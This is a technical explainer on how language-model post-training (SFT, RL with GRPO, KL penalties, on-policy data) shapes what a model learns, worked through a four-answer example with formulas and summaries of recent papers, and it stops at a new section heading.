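# How post-training on a language model's own output changes what it learns

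## From completing documents to producing scored answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Companies build one in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to continue documents, most of them from the web. This produces a base model. Everything after that is post-training, which has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate chosen example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes responses itself, a scorer rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. By this last stage, the model learns mostly from its own text. Researchers disagree about how much that matters in its own right, because the switch from SFT to RL also changes the scoring and the goal of training.

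The sequence became standard with InstructGPT, an adaptation of OpenAI's GPT-3 model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how hired labelers wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the score in RL. These steps took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Post-training has since come to use more compute than pretraining. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%.

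### Tokens and the pretraining loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a document $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ gives the probability of the whole:

$$P_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

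Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining looks for parameters that make real documents probable. It does so by lowering a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over documents from the pretraining collection $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}$. The actual next token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness, so a popular misconception is a good prediction if web pages repeat it often enough.

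An answer is one plausible continuation of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", but the line could also open a geography quiz, where another question would follow. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model follows the prompt with the same question about Germany and then about Italy. The same model may well put a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It has the fact, but stating it is not the most likely continuation of the original prompt.

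When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random webpage.

Many recent base models are less purely document completers than GPT-3 was. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several of them on questions presented without any surrounding format. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the questions. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, and the paper calls it a nearly pure base model. One likely reason for these differences is midtraining, an extra phase between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and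 Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as mixing general text with specialised material, often including text in instruction format. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) also lists question-answer pairs and instruction data among the usual ingredients.

Some developers also add agentic traces, which are records of multi-step work with tools. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) compared two versions of a base model, one midtrained with such traces and the other midtrained without them, after identical SFT. The version with traces scored 3.0 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 6.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. So the "base model" in an experiment may already answer questions or handle tools, and in that case comparing it with its finished version will underestimate the effect of post-training.

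### Supervised fine-tuning: new text, same loss

SFT keeps the next-token loss but replaces the documents with conversations. A chat template turns each conversation into a single string, with markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin and end. Training usually counts the loss only on the assistant's tokens, so the user's words serve as context but the model isn't trained to predict them. Lambert describes two conventions for conversations with several exchanges: counting the loss on every assistant reply, or only on the last.

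The updates are also smaller. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the parameters, was thirty times smaller in SFT ($1\times10^{-5}$) than in pretraining ($3\times10^{-4}$).

After SFT, the question about France ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the text that comes next, but in the training examples an answer follows that marker, so "The capital of France is Paris" becomes the probable continuation.

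People mostly wrote the examples in 2022, but later recipes relied heavily on model output. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, primarily human-written. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For its R1 model of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples, largely by sampling from a checkpoint of the same model late in an earlier RL stage and filtering the results. Research models are also trained on synthetic data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used 200,000 conversations from NVIDIA's public datasets, half of them synthetic chat dialogues, and computed the loss only on assistant responses.

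This matters for any comparison of SFT with RL, because both often train on model-written text. In a case like R1's, the SFT text comes from a model closely related to the one being trained.

### Reinforcement learning: sample, score, update

In RL, researchers call the model a policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The network is the same as before, and this probability is still the product of its next-token probabilities. A rollout is a complete sampled response, or the complete sequence of actions when the model uses tools.

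*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives a small, fully specified example of the loop. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion parameters, on counting problems, each with a single whole-number answer. At every step, the software drew 8 prompts and sampled 8 responses to each from the current model. A checker compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The software then updated the parameters once, and the next step sampled from the updated model. Over 300 steps, the model wrote 19,200 responses. Other recipes replace the checker with a reward model, which predicts what a human judge would prefer, but the loop is the same.

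Raw rewards make a noisy signal, so the algorithm converts them into advantages. An advantage is a response's score relative to other responses to the same prompt. Chaudhry used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, which computes the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_k$ are the rewards of the $k$ responses in the group and std is their standard deviation. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

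The SFT loss and the basic policy-gradient loss now look very similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[A(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

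- $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that position, and $|y|$ its length.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed collection of prompts with chosen responses, and $\mathcal{X}$ a collection of prompts alone.
- $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the current model samples the response.
- $A(x,y)$ is the advantage. The training software treats it, and the sampled text, as fixed when it computes the update.

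The logarithm in the second formula has a different origin from the one in the first. RL sets out to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. The gradient of $J$, written $\nabla_\theta J$, is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

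The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, so a batch of rollouts can estimate it. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average unchanged, because $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the gradient is zero. For the same reason, the average update would be zero if every rollout received the same reward. Training a model on its own fresh text, without selection or scoring, therefore doesn't change it in any particular direction on average.

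The SFT and RL losses differ in where $y$ comes from and in the weight on each response. In SFT the weight is always 1. In RL it varies and can be negative, in which case the update makes the response less likely, something SFT never does directly. *GFT* (2026) and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both treat SFT as a special case of RL in which the only rewarded response is an exact copy of the example.

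SFT also gives a denser signal than GRPO. It supplies a target for every token, whereas GRPO assigns one number to a response that may run to thousands of tokens. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) argues that the denser signal has a drawback. A demonstration does not mark which of its tokens matter for solving the task, so SFT has to fit the incidental wording along with the useful steps. A reward carries far less information, but that information is about whether the response succeeded. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for why RL can work while adjusting very few parameters.

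SFT and RL also differ when a question has several correct answers. If one of those answers appears much more often in the examples than the rest, SFT pushes it up the most. In the mathematical model in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), RL with a reward for correctness initially pushes all the correct answers up by nearly the same amount.

### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data is text sampled from the current version of the model in training. Off-policy data comes from people, other models, or clearly different versions of the same model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, on this distinction. They separate it from the older contrast between offline and online learning, which concerns whether the dataset stays fixed or keeps growing during training.

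Who wrote the training text matters because each token depends on the tokens before it. Off-policy examples train the model to continue openings someone else wrote, which can include good openings it would rarely produce itself. On-policy training covers the openings the model does produce, including its false starts.

The term "on-policy" is often used more loosely than its definition allows. Lambert notes that in classical RL, on-policy data has to come from exactly the current model, while much work on preference training applies the term to text from the checkpoint that training started from. Even RL systems rarely meet the strict standard. Large ones generate text and train at the same time, so a rollout may come from parameters that are several updates old. The programs that generate text and train the model can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters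 because they handle numerical precision differently. Engineers correct for these gaps by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it, usually with a cap on the ratio. It is safest to treat "on-policy" as a matter of degree and to check how old the samples were in each study.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and its value depends on which of them supplies the samples. Let $\pi_\star$ be a target distribution over responses and $\pi_\theta$ the model. Then

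$$\text{Forward: }\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\star}\big[\log\pi_\star(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{Reverse: }\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\star)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\star(y\mid x)\big]$$

Forward KL averages over the target's samples and is large when the model gives low probability to something the target often produces. Reverse KL averages over the model's samples and is large when the model often produces something the target rarely produces.

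Suppose the target answers the question about France with a bare "Paris" half the time and a full sentence the other half. A model that writes "Paris" 99% of the time has a forward KL of 1.61 and a reverse KL of 0.64. If the model never writes the full sentence, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.69. If instead the target writes "Paris" 99% of the time and the model splits evenly, the forward KL is 0.64 and the reverse KL is 1.61. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for rarely giving an answer that is common in the target, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for often giving one that is rare in the target.

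KL divergence also appears inside many RL recipes as a brake. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before RL, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

in which a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. Many recipes for training on mathematics and code leave the brake out, and Chaudhry set $\beta$ to zero.

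### Three changes at once

Between pretraining and RL, the author of the text changes, and so do the signal that judges it and the quantity that training maximises.

| Stage | Author of the text | Signal | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people writing for other purposes | The actual next token | Log-probability of the documents |
| SFT | People, other models or earlier versions of the model | The actual next token in chosen responses | Log-probability of those responses |
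| RL | The current model | A score for each response | Expected score, often minus a KL penalty |

Each of the three can change without the others. In on-policy distillation, for example, the model writes the text but a teacher model judges every token, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes as on-policy sampling with a dense signal. But most studies change several things at once. All three differ between a base model and its finished chat version, and between SFT on human answers and RL.

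Chaudhry's experiment shows that these effects are hard to separate even by design. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples responses from the base model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. Both methods used model-written text, the same prompts and the same checker. In the main comparison, GRPO reached 77.8% on new problems and rejection sampling reached 66.9%. When Chaudhry had rejection sampling draw new samples from the current model in three rounds, it closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. That figure can't be taken as the full share due to on-policy text, because GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times and also learned from wrong responses, which rejection sampling discarded.

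*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) treats the source of the text as much more important, concluding that on-policy data is the main cause of its success in shortening a model's reasoning without losing accuracy. With the same SFT loss, training on fresh samples from the current model shortened the reasoning quickly and preserved accuracy, while training on fixed datasets shortened it only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy. The two results need not conflict, because shortening a model's existing reasoning is a different task from raising its accuracy on hard problems.

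For this reason, each kind of evidence needs to be interpreted separately. A mathematical analysis can change one factor and hold the others constant, but only under simplifying assumptions. Controlled experiments come closest to that in practice, usually with small models and narrow tasks. Published recipes report what worked when a company changed many things at once. Measurements on released models cover the systems people use, but the versions compared usually differ in more than one way. Tests of successive checkpoints can show at which stage a behaviour appeared, but not which feature of that stage produced it. Incident reports describe real failures, usually without a second training run for comparison.

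## What the mathematics says each stage aims at

Every training objective has a best possible model, the one with the lowest loss or highest score. That model is where a stage of training would end with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent any distribution, and an optimiser that always finds the optimum. No real training run has all three, but working out the best possible model still helps to separate the effects of the objective from those of the text or the optimiser.

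A prompt with four possible answers can illustrate most of the results. Before post-training, the model assigns probability 0.60 to one wrong answer and probabilities 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 to three correct answers, A, B and C. It is therefore correct 40% of the time.

### SFT copies the source of its examples

Let $\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the source of the examples, whether a person or another model, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The average SFT loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

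$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(\pi_{\text{data}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first part, $H$, is the entropy of the source. It measures how varied the source's responses are, and training can't change it. The second part is the forward KL to the source, which is zero when the model gives every response the same probability as the source does. The same algebra applies to pretraining, with web documents as the source. Correctness can affect the loss only through the choice of examples.

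Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, with a finite training set, the target is strictly the set itself, not the author who produced it. If each prompt has a single response, a model that repeats that response word for word minimises the loss exactly. Training usually stops well short of this, and what the model learns for other prompts depends on how the network generalises, which the formula does not describe.

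Suppose now that a teacher who always gives answer C writes the examples for the four-answer prompt. The forward KL reaches zero only when the model gives C probability 1. That model is always correct, but it lies $\log(1/0.01)=4.61$ nats from the starting model. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

Suppose instead that the developer uses rejection sampling and runs SFT only on the starting model's own correct answers. The examples contain A, B and C in the proportions 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025. A model that matches these proportions is also always correct, and it is only 0.92 nats from the starting model, because filtering multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 2.5 and $\log 2.5=0.92$.

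Both cases use the same loss and reach the same accuracy, so the gap between 0.92 and 4.61 comes entirely from the source of the text. Text from an outside author doesn't always move the model that far. Training on demonstrations that all gave answer A would move it 1.20 nats, because the starting model already gave that answer 30% of the time. The distance depends on how improbable the examples were under the starting model, and a model's own samples are rarely improbable under that model.

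### RL with a KL penalty reweights the starting model

RL has no set of examples to copy. Its target comes from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the scorer. Korbak and colleagues show that, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The formula takes each response's original probability, multiplies it by a factor that grows with its reward, and divides by $Z$ so that the total is 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms, which gives $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=\log\pi_\beta(y)-r(y)/\beta+\log Z$. Putting this into the penalty makes the two reward terms cancel:

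$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, raising the penalised score is the same as lowering the reverse KL to $\pi_\beta$. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the reward supplying the evidence, and $\pi_\beta$ as the posterior.

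In the four-answer example, suppose a correct answer has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The weight of each correct answer is multiplied by $e^2=7.39$, and the normalising constant $Z$ is 3.56. The penalised optimum is then correct 83% of the time.

| Model | Wrong | A | B | C | KL from start (nats) | Penalised score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 |
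| Penalised optimum | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Correct samples only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Always A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.61 | −1.30 |

Removing the remaining wrong answers would add 0.17 to the reward and 0.26 to the penalty, so the optimum keeps them.

For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the share of correct answers at the optimum in closed form. If the starting model is correct with probability $p$, the share is

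$$\mu=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The same value of $\beta$ therefore affects easy and hard prompts very differently. At $\beta=0.5$, accuracy rises from 90% to 98.5% on an easy prompt, but only from 1% to 7% on a hard one. Dymetman calculates that an optimum with 90% correct answers requires $\beta=0.45$ for a model that starts at 50% and $\beta=0.23$ for one that starts at 10%, and suggests that developers specify the target share directly.

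As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the penalised optimum approaches the starting model restricted to its correct samples, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Its distance from the starting model approaches $-\log p$, or 0.92 nats in the example. RL with a very weak penalty therefore has the same ideal end point as SFT on the model's own correct samples, although RL minimises reverse KL and SFT minimises forward KL. If the network can match the target exactly, doing so minimises KL in both directions. The direction matters when the network can't match the target, or when training stops before it does.

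### Rare answers stay rare

The penalised optimum multiplies the probabilities of all three correct answers by the same factor, 2.08, so C rises only from 1% to 2%. *SAGE* (2026) attributes the neglect of rare but correct reasoning to this shared factor, which keeps initially rare solutions rare relative to common ones.

Sampling sets a tighter limit, because a training run gets rewards only for the answers it samples, whereas the formula for the optimum covers every possible answer. A batch of sixteen samples from the starting model includes C with probability $1-0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. If C were the only correct answer, every reward in the other 85% of batches would be zero, and GRPO would get no signal from them.

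Demonstrations don't have this limit, because a single example of C raises its probability at once, however rarely the model would have produced it. This is the main theoretical argument for training on text the model didn't write, and the drawback is the 4.61 nats in the example.

### Without a penalty, the route decides the end point

When $\beta$ is zero, the score is the share of correct answers. The last three models in the table all score 1, although they are very different.

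Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone inevitably makes a model collapse onto very few responses. Even a perfect reward and perfect exploration would not prevent this, they say, because any probability placed on a less than optimal response lowers the expected reward. This holds when one response scores higher than all others, as is usual with a reward model that gives finely graded scores. But when a checker returns only 0 or 1, the objective has infinitely many equally good optima, as Dymetman shows, so where training ends depends on the route it takes.

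Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the route leads to a model close to the starting one. Their proof begins with a lemma about rejection sampling. Let $p$ be the current model and $S$ the set of correct answers. For any distribution $q$ that produces only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big)-\log p(S)$$

where $p(\cdot\mid S)$ is the current model after filtering. The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ is the filtered model. Among all distributions that are always correct, rejection sampling therefore gives the one closest to the model that supplied the samples. For the model that always answers C, the two terms are 3.69 and 0.92, which add up to the 4.61 nats in the table.

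Shenfeld and colleagues then show that, with a reward of 0 or 1, a policy-gradient step points in the same direction as an SFT step on the model's own correct samples. Only the size differs, by a factor equal to the current success rate. This lets them describe RL as a repeated pair of operations:

1. Filter the current model's distribution so that only correct answers remain.
2. Find the policy, among those the network can represent, with the lowest forward KL to the filtered distribution.

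Their theorem states that, even without a penalty, this process converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In the four-answer example, a fully flexible model would reach that policy in one round. The usual labels fit only loosely, since the second operation allows on-policy RL to be described as a series of forward-KL problems.

The theorem assumes that the set of answers is finite and the reward is 0 or 1. In the main text, it also assumes that the available policies form a convex family, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. The proof in the appendix instead uses an exponential family, in which the mixing applies to log-probabilities. The proof also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer a nonzero probability, and that some policy in the family is always correct. Taken literally, those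 two conditions contradict each other whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result makes sense only as a statement about a limit that training approaches. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form such a family, which may prevent exact convergence.

The theorem also assumes that the second operation fits exactly in every round, or that its errors over all rounds add up to a finite total. Actual RL takes one small gradient step and then samples again, which can change the outcome, as the four-answer example shows.

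A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability. If the model has one adjustable logit for each answer, and plain gradient ascent raises the expected reward in very small steps, the logit of each correct answer rises at a rate proportional to that answer's current probability. A, B and C would rise together if they started out equally likely, but A starts ahead, so its lead grows. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, A has 95.3% of the probability, B has 3.4% and C has 0.3%, which is less than C had before training. With further training, A's probability approaches 100%. The fitting errors shrink too slowly in this case for their total to stay finite, so the theorem doesn't apply.

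At 99% accuracy this model is 1.02 nats from the start, compared with 0.86 for the closest model of that accuracy. Even a model that has collapsed completely onto A is only 1.20 nats from the start, about a quarter of the distance to C. The theorem's broad claim that on-policy RL ends near its starting point holds up well here, but training loses the variety of the filtered model, so a small KL divergence from the start does not rule out a severe loss of variety.

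*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. The cause is narrower in the four-answer case. Expected reward is the same however probability is divided among the correct answers, but the gradient steps favour whichever answer is already common.

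Adding a penalty removes the tie but may not protect variety. Dymetman tested this with strings of three symbols, where the checker accepted a string if its first and last symbols matched. The trained model chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it couldn't represent the filtered model. As the penalty weakened, accuracy rose and variety fell. At $\beta=0.2$ the model put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat one symbol, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on a single string. Other models with the same restriction came much closer to the filtered model, but they were correct less often, and accuracy counts for more when the penalty is weak.

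The collapse persisted for very small $\beta$ even after Dymetman gave the model enough memory to represent the target. Starting training from a solution found with a stronger penalty reduced the collapse substantially, so the problem in that case was again how training searched for the optimum, not the optimum itself.

### One peak or two

A mode is a peak of a distribution, which here means a cluster of responses with high probability. Textbooks call forward KL mode-covering because it favours a model that covers every peak of the target, and reverse KL mode-seeking because it lets a model cover only one. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL forgets less than SFT in language models, and so did Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) in *Retaining by Doing*. Lambert observes that the textbook descriptions suggest the opposite.

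To explain the mismatch, Chen and colleagues simulated learning with bell curves on a line. The ideal distribution had two peaks, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the new task. They measured how much of each peak the model covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forward-KL runs trained on samples from the new peak, and the reverse-KL runs trained on the model's own samples.

In the first version, the model was a single bell curve that started over the old peak. By the time it had gained 0.9 on the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of the old one under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The loss was slightly smaller under forward KL, as the textbook view predicts.

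In the second version, the model had two bell curves, one already over the old peak and the other some way from the new one. Training could adjust each curve's position and width and the share of probability between them. For the same gain of 0.9, forward KL now lost 0.12 of the old peak, while reverse KL left it largely intact. Forward KL first stretched the second curve towards the new examples and then drew probability away from the old peak. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and barely changed the first.

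Chen and colleagues consider the two-peaked version closer to a real language model, which already has many kinds of response. The simulation shows that mode-seeking does not always lead to forgetting. It is weaker evidence that the direction of KL explains forgetting in practice, because the shape of the model mattered more than the direction. A second curve cut the forward-KL loss from 0.64 to 0.12. The forward-KL examples also came only from the new peak. If they had come from both peaks in the right proportions, forward KL would have been lowest when the two-curve model matched the full target, including the old peak.

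The simulation also puts old knowledge and the new task in one distribution, so raising the probability of one must lower the probability of the other. In a language model, old and new abilities mostly concern different prompts, and the probabilities of the possible answers to each prompt add up to 1 separately. Learning to solve equations therefore takes no probability away from answers about history. It can damage those answers only by changing parameters that both kinds of answer share, which the simulation's bell curves on a line don't represent.

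### The author of the text and the direction of KL are separate choices

So far, SFT has come with forward KL and someone else's text, and RL with reverse KL and the model's own. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that nothing forces these pairings. They study distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Their loss is

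$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid y_{<t}),\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $\rho$ is the model that generates the text, which can be either of them. $\rho$ determines which partial responses the student trains on, and $D$, either forward or reverse KL, determines how training compares the two models' next-token probabilities after each partial response. All four combinations of $\rho$ and $D$ are possible when the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token are available.

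The familiar pairings have a mathematical basis. Summing the token-level forward KL over text from the teacher gives the forward KL between whole responses, and summing the token-level reverse KL over text from the student gives the reverse KL between whole responses. The crossed combinations generally give neither. These identities concern only the value of the loss, so they don't imply that the familiar pairings train better. The training software treats the sampled text as fixed, so an update ignores how changing an early token would alter everything after it. Even training on student text with token-level reverse KL therefore doesn't follow the true gradient of the reverse KL between whole responses.

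The gradients show what each direction does at a single position. Differentiating with respect to the student's logit for token $v$ gives

$$\text{Forward: }\;\pi_S(v)-\pi_T(v)\qquad\qquad\text{Reverse: }\;\pi_S(v)\Big[\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)\Big]$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient. In this example, the four answers are four tokens at one position, the starting model is the student, and the teacher gives C probability 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. In the last two columns of the table, a positive number means the update raises the token's logit.

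| Token | Student | Teacher | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.01 | −0.59 | −0.28 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.29 | +0.07 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.97 | +0.96 | +0.08 |

Forward KL strongly pushes up C, the teacher's choice. Reverse KL pushes C up only about one-twelfth as strongly, because the push is multiplied by the student's small probability for C. It even raises B more than C, although the teacher gives B a very low probability. If the student's probability for C were close to zero, the reverse-KL push on C would almost disappear, while the forward-KL push would stay near its maximum.

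Reverse KL can also produce very large updates when the student often chooses a token that the teacher almost rules out, because the logarithm in its formula has no upper limit. Each forward-KL entry lies between −1 and 1. In a two-token example from Piskorz and colleagues, the student gives each token probability one half and the teacher gives the first token probability $\delta$. The reverse-KL entries then have size $\tfrac14\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$, which is 1.15 when $\delta = 0.01$ and 3.45 when $\delta = 10^{-6}$, while the forward-KL entries never exceed one half.

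From these formulas, Piskorz and colleagues derive a bound on how much the author of the text can matter. Suppose that $L$ limits how strongly a change in the parameters can move the logits. Replacing author $\rho$ with author $\rho'$ then changes the average forward-KL update by at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,L\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\rho,\rho')$$

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two authors' probabilities for each response. Authors who write similar text produce similar updates. Reverse KL has no bound of this kind unless the ratios between student and teacher probabilities are also limited, because a slight change in the text can bring in a point where the two models disagree enormously.

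The analysis suggests that the author should matter more under reverse KL than under forward KL, and Piskorz and colleagues then found this pattern in small Llama and Qwen models. The analysis doesn't prove that result, because the bound covers only a single update and is loose when the two authors write very different text, as a person and a language model often do. Small differences can also build up over thousands of updates.

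### What the formulas leave to experiment

None of these results connects divergence on a new task to the loss of old abilities. The formulas for the four-answer prompt describe only the model's answers to that prompt. A model that moves 4.61 nats on that prompt might change its answers elsewhere a lot or hardly at all, depending on which parameters changed. Shenfeld and colleagues treat the link as an empirical regularity and say they lack a mechanistic account of why larger shifts disrupt earlier knowledge.

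The formulas for the optimum also omit the learning rate, since they describe end points. Two runs with the same objective and the same text can stop at different places if one takes larger steps or more of them. So when researchers compare SFT and RL using only one learning rate each, they can mistake an effect of step size for an effect of who wrote the text.

Every result here also takes the reward as given. In the four-answer example, suppose a faulty reward model scores the wrong answer 1.2 and the correct ones 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the penalised optimum is then correct 31% of the time, down from 40% before training.

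## What theory says about a model that reads its own output

An ideal SFT model gives every response the same probability as its source does, so its text is indistinguishable from the source's. Real models fall short of this, so it matters whether the words before the next token come from the training data or from the model. During pretraining and SFT, they come from the training data, so even if the model gives the correct third word a low probability, it still predicts the fourth word from the correct third. When the model generates text, its later predictions all depend on the third word it produced, right or wrong.

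Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias in work on text and covariate shift in work on robots or vehicles. Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a learner learns to imitate an expert from recordings. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's next action in each recorded situation. Pretraining and SFT are behaviour cloning if each token is treated as an action and the text before it as the situation.

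### Errors that grow with the square of the length

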